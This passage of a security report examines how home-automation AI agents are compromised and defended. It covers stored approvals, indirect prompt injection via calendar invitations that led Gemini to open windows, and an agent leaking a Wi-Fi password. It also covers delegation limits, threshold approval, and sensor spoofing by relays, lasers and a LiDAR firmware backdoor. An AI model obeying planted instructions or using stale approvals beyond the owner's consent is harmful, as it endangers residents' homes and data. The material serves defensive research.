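Goose stores approvals by tool name, and its exposure reached 1.00 after one task. Gemini CLI stores them by command name, and its exposure rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.84 after 64. Codex and OpenCode match actions more narrowly, and their exposure reached only 0.12 and 0.11 after 64 tasks.

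Zhang and colleagues then tested whether stored approvals help an attacker who plants instructions in material that the agent reads. They ran 508 attack cases on six language models, with a simulated permission layer based on the real agents, and split the success rate into three factors:

Pr(success) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(no prompt | attempt) × Pr(success | no prompt)

The middle factor is the chance that the harmful action goes ahead without the user being asked. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, the product is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 28%. With no stored approvals, the middle factor is zero, so the product is too. The model attempted the harmful action about as often in both conditions (37% of cases without a history and 41% with one), so the difference came almost entirely from the permissions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest increase, to 35.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful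 action in only one case at each history length, and no attack on it succeeded.

The zero starting point overstates how well the permission prompt works, because it is based on the assumption that a prompt always stops the attack. Some users approve whatever appears on the screen. With those users, attacks would succeed more often even before any approvals were stored, and stored approvals would increase the success rate by less.

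Narrower approvals made the attacks less successful. Among the four most affected models, attack success after 64 tasks fell from 11–35% when an approval covered a whole tool to 1–4% when it covered one exact resource. Limiting each approval to one task reduced attack success to zero, but the user then has to approve the same action again for every new task.

The team also ran 55 cases on the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose in which the approved command stayed the same while a program, file or setting it relied on changed. Stored approvals raised the attackers' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points, with the smallest increase on Codex. Requiring an exact match on the command offers limited protection here, because the user approved the effect the command had at the time.

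Okta's testers found the same problem outside coding. A user had chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later used that permission to fetch a Wi-Fi password and pass it to an attacker.

HearthNet's leases avoid most of this, because a lease becomes void as soon as the recorded state changes. However, the root agent can still issue a new lease based on an outdated instruction. For example, a resident might tell the root agent in July to let the decorator in whenever he asks, then forget to cancel the instruction when the work is finished. If the decorator asks in October, the root agent writes a new lease with the current commit. The guard receives a lease that is seconds old and cannot detect that the consent behind it dates from July.

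### Willing insiders

An insider can pass every check without deceiving any of them. A housemate with full rights to the front door can order it open for a burglar from her own phone and account while she is at home. The lease and the presence reading are both accurate. Stronger logins, signed messages and short-lived tokens would not stop her, because she has not stolen or forged anything. If she later says that someone must have taken over her account, the guard's record is consistent with her story.

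None of the incidents above involved a willing insider, so the evidence for this route is indirect. NVIDIA's testers came closest, since they used agents as ordinary authorised colleagues might. The forged messages on the home test bed also came from a client with a valid login. That study's list of attackers includes a rogue agent inside the group, such as one with a malicious add-on.

An insider should be able to do only what the owner has authorised her to do. NVIDIA's finding shows how she can do more when an agent lets her use someone else's credentials. If her own rights are enough to do harm, the remaining defence is to require a second person's agreement.

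### Agents misled by what they read

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will process. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in outside material, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model mistakes them for part of its task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result can be worse than one wrong answer, because an agent that accepts a false goal will plan and use its tools to pursue it.

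*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistants, using the researchers' own accounts and homes. The attacker needed the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation containing instructions. When the victim later asked the assistant about upcoming meetings, it read the invitation too. In two of the paper's 14 scenarios, the assistant opened the windows of an apartment and switched on its boiler.

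The attacker acted through the assistant, without logging in as the user or stealing a credential. The assistant was working in the user's session with permissions the user had granted, so the home devices received a genuine command from the real assistant. The attacker could control whatever the assistant could, including calendars, email and other applications on the phone.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a scale they adapted from a car security standard. Those ratings apply to the assistants as they were in early 2025, before Google responded with confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, classifiers that look for injected instructions, and stricter handling of links. The researchers rated the remaining risk with defences in place as very low to medium.

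In Gemini, one model plans the work and directs specialised agents, including one for home devices. The planning model was both the user's assistant and the home agent's principal, so when untrusted text misled it, it gave the home agent orders on an attacker's behalf. An agent that others obey becomes a compromised principal as soon as it acts on planted instructions, even if all its keys are safe.

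In HearthNet, planted text therefore does more harm when it misleads the root agent than when it misleads a manager. But a misled manager can compromise the root agent above it by repeating the planted claim in a proposal that the root agent accepts. The manager needs no more authority than any other peer to do this.

The owner also has to recover differently from an injection than from a theft. Revoking a stolen credential ends the attacker's access, but after an injection a new credential goes to the same misled agent, and the planted text may still be in the calendar or the agent's long-term memory. Wang and colleagues warn that poisoned memory can keep influencing an agent long after its source has disappeared, so the owner has to find and remove the text before the root agent can safely issue leases again.

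## Dividing authority so that one compromised principal is not enough

An attacker who takes over HearthNet's root agent can open the front door because a single principal decides who may unlock it and writes the lease. Saltzer and Schroeder described two remedies in 1975. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the rights it needs for its job, so an accident or a takeover does less damage. Under separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys, and different people or programs hold them. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, so a thief who steals one key still can't open the box.

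Least privilege would keep the manager that runs the lights from controlling the lock. It does little against a compromised root agent, because granting unlocks is part of that agent's job. The owner has to split that job so that one compromised principal can't grant an unlock alone.

### Separate keys and credential brokers

Dividing authority starts with giving each agent an identity separate from its user's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to do this and to avoid shared or long-lived credentials. If an agent borrows its user's login, it has all the user's rights, and nobody can tell from the log which of the two acted.

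*AID-Guard* also separates keys by role. The system follows an action from the user's approval to its effect at an outside service, such as an email provider. Different keys sign the user's original approval, the confirmation that the user is present, the permission to act and the log entries. Someone who steals the confirmation key can fake the user's presence but cannot forge the original approval. The key that signs permissions is useless by itself, because the server rejects any permission that is not in its own record of those it has issued. An attacker who takes over that record, the gateway, the key for user approvals or the component that holds the service's credentials can still defeat the guarantee that depends on it.

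A credential broker holds credentials so that the agent doesn't have to. The agent requests an action, and the broker checks the request, then either uses the credential itself or issues a short-lived token. METR's attacker got a key by asking an agent for it, which would have failed if a broker had held the key. The attacker could still have sent requests through the agent, but only while the agent was running. OpenAI adds that shutting off a broker stops it from issuing new tokens, but tokens already issued stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

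AID-Guard is designed for an attacker who controls the agent completely and may also hold a compromised user's ordinary credentials. To test full control of the agent, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. They submitted 44 harmful sequences of actions directly, without a model that might refuse. All 44 did harm without AID-Guard and none did with it, and AID-Guard also allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. The attacker had none of the trusted keys, and the researchers built the list of approved actions from the benchmark's own solutions, so the test shows how well AID-Guard enforces a correct list.

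Such narrow permissions stopped the agents from completing many ordinary tasks. When the user's approval covered each exact action once, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 tasks, down from 41 without protection, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. Of the 38 failures that occurred only with protection, 33 came from calling an approved function with arguments that did not match the approval. In a later run, replacing the exact rule with one that approved a type of action for up to three uses raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. No attack succeeded under either rule.

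### Leases that narrow at each delegation

When the root agent delegates to a manager and the manager delegates to a helper, each should receive no more authority than the one above it. Tallam's intersection rule does this for lists of permissions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds prohibitions and a budget. He defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. Delegation combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

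S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each delegation can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. The budget uses a score for each resource to cap the total harm that the chain may risk. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can still affect never grows from one delegation to the next, provided each child agent inherits what its parent has already spent. Without that rule, an agent near its limit could create a child with a fresh budget.

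A long-running agent may ask for more authority because it has performed well so far. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that the agent often produces the evidence of its own performance, such as test results or a record of completed tasks. In their model, the user sets a ceiling B when granting authority. If the agent proposes authority P, the monitor allows only P ∩ B. Good performance can give the agent more authority within that ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

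The grant also lists the changes to the agent under which it remains valid. If the agent gains a tool that is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant, even when the agent asks for nothing new. A root agent that acquired a web browser would lose its power to issue unlock leases until the resident renewed the grant. This is sensible because planted instructions could reach the agent through the browser. The paper offers a proof but no experiments, and the proof assumes that the monitor observes every protected action and is never wrong about what an action might do.

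Narrow leases help only if the guard applies them one at a time. Suppose that the store holds two leases, one that lets the manager switch on the hall light and another that lets a different agent unlock the front door. A careless guard might check that some lease names the manager and that some lease covers the door. Both statements are true, so it would open the door for a manager that has no right to it. The correct test is that a single lease ℓ meets every condition:

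∃ℓ [grantee(ℓ) = s ∧ unlock ∈ scope(ℓ) ∧ …]

This rule, single-lease attribution, also lets an investigator trace an action to the grant that allowed it. AID-Guard enforces a strict form, in which every effect traces back to exactly one use of one permission and each use authorises at most one effect. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tools on remote servers. Its leases specify the sender, the program that should run the call, the operation and its limits. If that program passes work to another protected service, the second step needs its own lease unless the first lease lists that service as permitted. In largely simulated tests, the full system blocked every kind of attack tried, including reuse of a lease at a later step, and preserved every legitimate task.

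### Permitted actions that do harm together

A principal can do damage without exceeding any single permission. An agent that may read confidential files and send outside email can use both permissions to leak the files. A family might let an agent switch off the hall camera for privacy and unlock the door for guests, but not want it to do both on the same evening. Muruaga's X lists such pairs, and a gateway outside the model compares each request with the actions already taken in the session. Longer lists catch an attacker who adds an intermediate step, such as copying a file before sending it.

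Muruaga tested the system on 609 AgentDojo pairs, each combining a user's task with an attack. The test inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate action, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model would fall for the attack. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without protection, depending on the domain and the attack, and never succeeded with it. Protection also cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for deletions, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for tampering with things like calendars and scheduled payments.

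Eighteen attacks got through. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four read files and then deleted them, a pair of actions that Muruaga had not put on the list. On another benchmark, removing just one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. The checks also blocked some legitimate work. In a separate test on 949 pairs, they reduced completion of the user's task by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the test simulated a person approving the actions that needed approval.

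Muruaga assumes that the attacker controls one principal, and the action history he uses covers only one session. His tests confirm that an attacker who splits the actions across two sessions is not stopped. Two compromised agents could also evade the defence if each performed one action of a forbidden pair.

Collusion is even harder to stop when honest agents need the same combination of access. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight organisations whose agents ran offices such as admissions and financial aid. Adding checks on identity, certificates, software and permissions raised the share of attacks stopped across 14 kinds from 43% to 84%. In the collusion case, a request gathered private data from two offices to build a combined profile of a person. The system stopped 31% of these attempts without the checks and 32% with all of them, a difference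 well within the noise.

The log flags every request for the combination, including honest ones, for a person to review. The researchers chose not to block these requests because one of their ordinary tasks also read from two offices. A list of forbidden pairs therefore works best where legitimate tasks rarely need those pairs. A family that often switches off the camera before letting in guests would have to accept either refusals or a review the next morning.

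### Proposing, granting, executing and recording

Companies already separate some of these roles for coding agents. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that may propose a fix but cannot merge it into the company's code. A malicious instruction hidden in the repository can then produce a bad proposal without changing the product. HearthNet also divides the roles, but a persuasive proposal can still mislead its root agent into granting a lease.

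*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a design for robots in which a person, rather than the language model, grants authority. The person signs a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the limits and an expiry time. The model plans the work, and a deterministic gate compares each planned action with the signed mission. If a sign in the corridor tells the robot to deliver medicine to Room 103 instead of Room 101, the model may propose the change, but the gate rejects it until someone signs a new mission.

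The paper reports 240 trials of attacks on two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the planted change in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This result was almost guaranteed, because each attack changed something that the signed mission specified. The trials involved no robot or simulator, and the paper calls them preliminary. The design is still an improvement on letting a model grant any request that persuades it.

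The resident's phone could sign a mandate to unlock the front door once between six and seven that evening, and the guard could require every lease to fall within that mandate. An attacker who misled the root agent could then unlock the door at most once, during that hour. An attacker who controlled the phone could sign any mandate, so this change moves the most dangerous authority from the model to the phone.

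The recorder needs separation for a different reason. If the root agent could edit the log, an attacker who controlled that agent could erase the evidence. HearthNet's recorder has no device credentials, so taking it over does not give an attacker control of any device.

### Separate machines and revocation

Separating keys or roles offers little protection if they all sit on one computer and an attacker gains full control of it. If the root agent, the guard and the state store ran on one desktop, a single break-in could give an attacker control of all three. OpenAI warns that the software connecting a model to its tools does not isolate anything by itself. Isolation comes from the limits that the surrounding system enforces on files, networks and processes.

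The experiments provide little evidence about this layer. AID-Guard's components ran as separate processes on one trusted computer, and Nguyen and Husain ran all eight organisations in a single process. The results show that the rules give the right answers, but not whether an attacker who broke into one machine could move to the next.

Once the owner discovers a takeover, she has to end the attacker's authority and stop whatever is already running. OpenAI treats these as separate operations, because ending a task may leave its tokens valid elsewhere, and revoking a credential may not stop work in progress. In AID-Guard, the server refuses to send a request if the revocation arrives before the server commits to sending it, but cannot recall the request if the revocation arrives later.

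For the front door, the owner should revoke the root agent's credential before advancing the commit to void the existing leases. Otherwise, the attacker can write new leases.

Revocation can work well once the owner knows which principal is compromised. When Nguyen and Husain's system refused requests from a compromised partner organisation, the share of attacks stopped rose from 37% to 93%, and most of the remaining trials had no score from any judge. Before the owner notices the compromise, only a rule that requires a second principal's agreement can stop an attacker whose stolen authority covers the action.

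### Threshold approval

Under threshold approval, an action needs valid approvals from at least k of n distinct principals. Chepuri and Srivastava reserve it for dangerous actions. Their gate gives each action a risk score and requires one approval below a first limit, two up to a second limit and t above that. A robot might need one approval to cross a public corridor, two to enter a restricted area and t to disable a safety device. The score depends on the action itself, so a model cannot lower it by describing the action more mildly. A household could require one approval on an ordinary evening and two after midnight.

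Suppose the approvers are the resident's phone, her partner's phone and an operator at an alarm company, and that a night-time unlock needs two of them. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The manager proposes the unlock, and the guard looks up how many approvals it needs.
2. The guard builds a record with the mission's identifier, the exact action, a summary of the current state, an expiry time and an approval counter. It computes a digest of the record, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes.
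3. Each approver's device displays the record and, if the approver agrees, signs the digest with its own key.
4. The guard verifies the signatures and counts the distinct approvers. It also confirms that the record has not expired, that the state still matches and that nobody has used the counter before.
5. If two approvals pass, the guard admits the command and marks the counter as used.

Each field prevents one kind of reuse. If the record omitted the action, an approval for the garage could open the front door. If it omitted the state, an approval given in normal mode would still work after the family switched to lockdown. The expiry time stops an attacker from saving an approval for next week, and the counter stops them from using it several times tonight.

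Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls fewer than t approvers has a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised high-risk action approved, meaning that the chance shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length grows. The attacker could forge a new approval, which the signature scheme makes practically impossible, or reuse an old one, which fails because the action, state, expiry time or counter no longer matches. Blocking reuse depends on the guard's record of the counters it has seen. This record has to survive a crash, because a guard restored from an old backup might be missing some of them.

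Their theorem uses a threshold signature, in which each approver holds a share of one key and any t shares can produce a signature. The system in Fernandez's *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) instead collects separate signatures and counts each person only once. It controls who may restart a halted AI agent. With two signatures required, it accepted none of 2,000 attempts by an attacker who had captured one key. The rule guarantees this result if the program is correct, so the test mainly checks the program. Fernandez states that the basic version, which requires one signature, does not protect against a compromised signer.

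### The arithmetic of two out of three

The theorem applies only while the attacker controls fewer than t approvers, so its practical value depends on how likely that is. If an attacker controls each of n approvers independently with probability p, the chance of controlling at least k is

P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n. For two out of three and p = 5%, this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single approver.

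A 2% chance of an event that compromises all the approvers together, such as a malicious update to an app they all use, raises the risk to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%. Nearly three-quarters of that risk comes from that shared event. The table compares several rules using these illustrative figures and the assumption that each approver is reachable 90% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Attacker controls enough approvers, independent failures | The same, with a 2% common cause | Enough approvers are reachable |
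|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 2.7% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 72.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99.1% |

If failures are independent, requiring all three approvals instead of two makes the risk 58 times lower. With the common cause, it lowers the risk only from 2.7% to 2.0%. It also locks the resident out more than a quarter of the time. Adding more approvers can't bring the risk below 2%, because the common cause affects all of them. With these figures, halving the probability of the common cause would help the owner more than adding two approvers.

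An attacker can also use a captured approver to withhold approval. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the two honest approvers can still open the door if both are reachable, which happens 81% of the time. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one captured approver can keep the door shut indefinitely.

### Approvers who fail together

Common causes of failure are easy to create by accident. Two phones may use the same account provider, and two services may store their tokens with the same vendor. The Salesloft breach exposed hundreds of organisations through one supplier. The guard in the example counts distinct keys, so it would accept two keys stored on one phone.

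Language models are especially doubtful as independent approvers. Three copies of one model that read the same persuasive text will often make the same mistake, so their three approvals are worth little more than one. Mixing models should help, because different models are vulnerable to different attacks. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, two of the five models never resisted the prompt injection case, while another resisted it 93% of the time. But an owner who picked the two weak models would have almost no protection. A better second approver is one that doesn't read the attacker's text, such as a person or a deterministic rule.

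Human approvers also weaken the rule by approving requests out of habit. Suppose each honest approver waves through a bad request 20% of the time. The attacker now gets a given approval with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%, and a 2-of-3 rule fails 14.5% of the time instead of 0.725%, even if the approvers' lapses are independent. The lapses may well be correlated, since each approver may assume that the other has checked the request. A 3-of-3 rule would lower the failure rate to 1.4%, but it would also reduce reachability, as the table shows.

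Zhang and Zhang note that narrow grants cause this kind of consent fatigue because they lead to repeated requests. OpenAI's guide recommends showing reviewers what a proposed action would do and what it would affect, and setting thresholds so that routine work proceeds without them. The advice is reasonable, although the guide has no data on how much it helps. A sleepy partner asked to approve opening the front door has a better chance of catching a bad request if the prompt reads "Unlock the front door now, 3:04 a.m., requested by the root agent" than if it reads "Allow action?"

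People will want an emergency override for when the other approvers are asleep or the network is down. If one person can use it alone, an attacker needs only that person's credential. If that credential has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the override raises the total risk from 0.725% to 1 − 0.95 × 0.99275, or about 5.7%, which is worse than the 5% risk of having a single approver and no threshold.

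A household can do better by keeping the override offline, for example as a metal key at a neighbour's house. The resident can still get in, but someone in another country who has stolen her chat account can't use the key. It also helps to let any one approver lock the door or revoke a lease, but require two to open the door at night. The list of approvers needs the same care, because anyone who can edit it alone can add their own signing keys. Fernandez requires a signed approval for any change to the list. That approval should meet the full threshold, because otherwise changing the list becomes a way around the threshold.

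### What a model should do when its principals are compromised

Some developers also give the model itself instructions for dealing with a compromised principal. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. *Claude's new constitution* lists the principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude and the end users. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that this hierarchy has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model's weights. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown.

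The rule mainly concerns who controls the model, which is a more serious matter than a homeowner's stolen chat account. The same response would still suit a root agent with good reason to think an intruder was giving it orders. The agent would stop issuing leases and leave the locks, the log and its own credentials alone.

Such a rule works only if the model notices the compromise, and a competent attacker leaves few signs of it. In Okta's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the person on the hijacked Telegram account as its owner. The rule also doesn't stop a thief who writes leases with a stolen credential, and it can lock out the resident if an attacker persuades the root agent that *she* is the impostor. Training makes a response more likely but doesn't guarantee it, which is why OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and relies on independent controls for containment.

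The model can still flag a suspicious request that the guard allows. For example, a request to open the door at three in the morning, from an account that has never asked for this before, may satisfy every condition in the policy. The owner can let the root agent refuse such a request at little risk, as long as the agent's approval never replaces the second signature.

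## How sensor evidence is falsified

Requiring two approvals for a night-time unlock adds little protection if both approvers rely on the same false reading. If the system wrongly reports that the resident is at the door, her partner and the alarm company may both approve the unlock in good faith.

An attacker can interfere with a presence reading at any stage before the guard uses it. Light or radio carries a signal from the scene to a sensor, where a transducer converts it into an electrical signal. The sensor's firmware turns this into a reading and sends it as a message, and another program records the reading in the state store. The table assumes that each sensor timestamps its readings and signs them with its own key, although the front-door policy does not require a signature.

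| Stage | Example at the front door | Device | Signature | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A thief carries the resident's phone, or holds a video of her up to the camera | Genuine | Valid | Current |
| Radio path | Two accomplices relay the phone's signal | Genuine | Valid | Current |
| Transducer | Light, sound or electromagnetic interference changes what the sensor measures | Genuine | Valid | Current |
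| Firmware | Altered software reports a person who is not there | Genuine hardware, altered software | Valid, if the altered software can use the sensor's key | Whatever the software writes |
| Message | An attacker copies or invents a reading on its way to the store | Named correctly, but not the sender | Valid on a copy, missing or invalid on an invention | Old on a copy |
| State store | An attacker overwrites the presence entry | Named correctly, but not the source | Not checked by the guard | Whatever the attacker writes |

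Interference with the scene, the radio path or the transducer happens before the sensor produces its reading, so the sensor signs and timestamps a false reading exactly as it would a true one.

### The scene

An attacker can falsify sensor evidence without touching the sensor, by changing what is in front of it. If someone plays a video of the resident on a tablet at the front door, the camera accurately records the tablet, but the recognition software may mistake the video for the resident. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats face-recognition entry systems as the simplest kind of AI that acts in the physical world, because an attacker can target only what the system perceives. These systems also have no later reasoning or planning step that might catch the mistake.

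Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes tests of two such models, OpenVLA and π0, on four groups of simulated tasks. One attack, VLA-Hijack, put an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to mislead the model, in the camera's view. Another added a second robot arm to the scene.

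| Attack | Tasks OpenVLA completed | Tasks π0 completed |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Hijack patch | 0–7% | 8–40% |
| Extra robot arm | 1–7% | 25–61% |

The ranges cover the four groups of tasks. Patches computed on only one group also lowered success on the other three. The extra arm lowered OpenVLA's success about as much as the patch did, although it was only an ordinary object in an unexpected place.

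These results come from a simulator, and a real patch has to keep working as the viewing angle, distance and lighting change. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have tested attacks on perception less thoroughly in the real world than in digital form. But they also point out that errors can build up in a moving robot, because one wrong movement changes the camera's next view, which can lead to another wrong movement.

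The survey separates patches from written messages that a robot reads correctly. For example, a burglar might tape a note to the door saying "Resident has arrived, please open". The system goes wrong only if it treats the note as evidence or as an order. To prevent this, it needs a rule about what a note on a door is allowed to influence. Better image recognition would not help, because the system already reads the note correctly.

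### The radio path

In a replay attack, an attacker records the signal a phone sends to open a lock and sends it again later. The lock can prevent this by sending the phone a new random number, called a challenge, each time. The phone must answer using its secret key, and a recorded answer will not match the new challenge.

In a relay attack, one device near the lock picks up the challenge and forwards it to a second device near the resident's phone, which may be in a bag at the office. The phone follows the protocol correctly and its answer returns by the same route, so the attackers get past the challenge without breaking any encryption.

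Bluetooth devices can estimate their distance from each other by the strength of the signal, but a relay that amplifies the signal makes a distant device seem close. Staat, Jansen and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Analog Physical-Layer Relay Attacks with Application to Bluetooth and Phase-Based Ranging*, using a car and a smart lock that accepted phones as keys. They unlocked the car and started its engine while the phone was more than 65 metres away.

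Some manufacturers also estimate distance from the phase of the radio waves, meaning how far each wave is through its cycle when it arrives. The researchers found that this could reveal a simple relay. They then modified their equipment to change the phase too, which let them manipulate the measured distance while relaying signals over 90 metres. Their prototype needed a cable between its two ends, so it would be practical in only some real burglaries.

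Three months later, researchers at the security company NCC Group published their own relay attacks. They unlocked a Tesla Model 3 with an iPhone that was 25 metres away and outside Bluetooth range, according to iTnews' *BLE ‘relay attack’ bad news for Tesla, digital locks*. They also attacked the Kevo, a home lock that opens when someone touches it while an authorised phone is nearby. *Kwikset/Weiser BLE Proximity Authentication in Kevo Smart Locks Vulnerable to Relay Attacks* (Khan, 2022) lists all versions of the lock as affected and scores the risk at 6.8 out of 10. The attacker must be within Bluetooth range of the resident's phone or key fob.

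Fernick (2022), in *BLE Proximity Authentication Vulnerable to Relay Attacks*, warns that the same weakness affects any system that treats a Bluetooth Low Energy connection as proof that two devices are close together, even if the connection is encrypted. The demonstrations date from 2022 and do not show how many of today's locks still work this way. An owner would need to find out whether a lock measures distance in a way that a relay cannot make appear shorter, as distance-bounding protocols are designed to do.

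### The transducer

Microphones can respond to light, and motion sensors can respond to sound. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on such effects, calls them out-of-band vulnerabilities and distinguishes two types of signal. An out-of-range signal is the kind the sensor measures but is too strong or has the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound at a microphone. A cross-field signal is a different kind, such as a laser beam at a microphone.

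In the simplest cross-field case, the interference adds to the real measurement. If x is the quantity that the sensor should measure and z is the interference, the output is

y = f(x) + g(z)

where f is the sensor's normal response and g is its unintended one. The firmware receives only y, so it cannot tell how much of the reading came from the attacker. It signs the total.

Xiao and colleagues compared the longest distances at which researchers had made such attacks work.

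| Interference | Target | Effect | Longest range shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Microphones | Voice commands that people cannot hear | About 20 m |
| Sound or ultrasound | Motion sensors | False movement | 7.7 m |
| Laser | Microphones | False voice commands | 25 m |
| Laser | Optical sensors | Blinding | More than 10 m |

Electromagnetic attacks through the air usually have a short range, often 10 centimetres or less. Interference sent through a power cable can travel farther, and researchers have used it to create false touches on a touchscreen.

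The distances make some attacks look easier than they are. An attacker usually needs a fixed mount to keep a laser on a small, distant target. Long-range ultrasound needs larger equipment, and electromagnetic attacks often need expensive, bulky equipment. Xiao and colleagues add that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack. However, ordinary product testing would miss many of these weaknesses, because it mainly checks how accurately a sensor measures the signals it was designed for.

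A false reading also does not always have the effect the attacker wants. Flight controllers can filter out most rapid oscillations in their motion readings because they already have to cope with vibration and wind. Software that recognises voices can reject an injected command if the voice is wrong. But a camera stabiliser may respond to false movement by shaking the camera.

An attacker at the front door can blind the camera more easily than make it show the resident. Blinding it does not open the door, because the camera then gives no evidence that she is present, and she can still get in with her phone. A more capable attacker would try to control the image. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes Phantom Menace, a method that aims patterns of light at a robot's camera and corrupts the image before any software processes it. The camera would still sign and date the corrupted image.

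### The firmware

An attacker who controls a sensor's firmware can choose the reading directly. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, demonstrated this with a LiDAR, a sensor that times laser pulses to measure distances and map points in three dimensions. They added malicious code that stayed inactive until it received a coded light signal from a handheld device. Once active, the code could shut down the sensor's output, add false objects or remove real ones.

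The signal worked outdoors from 300 feet (about 90 metres) and on a vehicle passing at about 35 miles per hour. Indoors, it also worked when reflected off a wall or ceiling. Hallyburton and Pajic report that they eventually activated the code in every trial but do not give a success rate per attempt.

In one recording, a program that detects people detected the false person in every frame in which it was walking. In another, the program detected it in 6,148 of 8,006 frames, or 77%. The program's average confidence in the false person was 0.35 and 0.37 in the two recordings, above its median of 0.21 for the real people in them. The density of points in the false person was within 5% of that of real pedestrians nearby, so a simple density check would not have exposed it.

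The most serious tests used an autonomous vehicle with its normal driving software, which combined the LiDAR's data with images from working cameras. The code had three effects:

- When it stopped the sensor's output, the vehicle made an emergency stop.
- When it put false people in the vehicle's path, the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its route.
- When it removed a traffic barrel from the data, the vehicle drove into the barrel.

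The vehicle treated missing data as a fault but accepted false data that looked normal. The LiDAR's messages kept their usual format and timing while the code hid the barrel.

The manufacturer's engineers helped install the code in a closed test environment, so this was not a flaw in the LiDAR as sold. The researchers showed each effect on the vehicle only once. Outdoor light occasionally activated the code, and the signal failed to pass through a commercial building's window. A real attacker would first have to get the code into the sensor, for example through a supplier or a software update. If a supplier added it before the manufacturer signed the firmware, the signature would be valid.

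### The message and the stored state

An attacker can also change a sensor's report on its way to the guard, without tampering with the sensor itself. In the earlier tests on a home messaging system, the broker accepted a copy of an old command. A broker with no protection against replay would accept a copied presence reading too.

Whether the copied reading opens the door depends on which device adds the timestamp. If the phone includes the time in the signed reading, the copy stops working after 30 seconds. If the home hub adds the time when a reading arrives, the attacker can send a reading from last month and it will look new.

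An attacker who controls the guard's clock can set it back to make an old reading seem recent. New readings from the resident's phone would then have timestamps in the future, so the guard would reject them. The resident might discover the attack when her phone stopped working with the guard.

The attack is even simpler for someone with write access to the state store, who only has to write "phone" and the current time. A signature on the original message does not help if the store keeps only those two values and the guard never sees the signature.

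Robots have the same weakness when they plan from a stored description of their surroundings. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker can falsify an object's position, or a report that an action succeeded, without giving the robot a malicious instruction. The robot then arrives at the wrong plan while trying to carry out its owner's request, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands does not detect the attack.

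### Telemetry, screenshots and tool output

Many agents have no physical sensors and learn about the world from other software. An agent that maintains computer systems, for example, relies on telemetry, the logs and measurements that those systems produce. Outsiders can influence telemetry because servers often record part of the data they receive.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which attackers sent crafted requests that left misleading entries in the telemetry. Agents that read these entries compromised the computer clusters they were supposed to maintain. Cleaning the telemetry using a method that accounted for its structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal work. The summary gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack works.

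In an attack like this, the log can accurately record a request the server received, including its time and text. The agent's mistake is to treat that text, which a stranger wrote, as a fact about the server.

The same thing could happen at home if the hub treated the resident as present whenever her phone's name appeared in the router's list of connected devices. A guest on the Wi-Fi could rename his own phone to match. The router would report the name correctly, and the store would record a presence reading from "phone".

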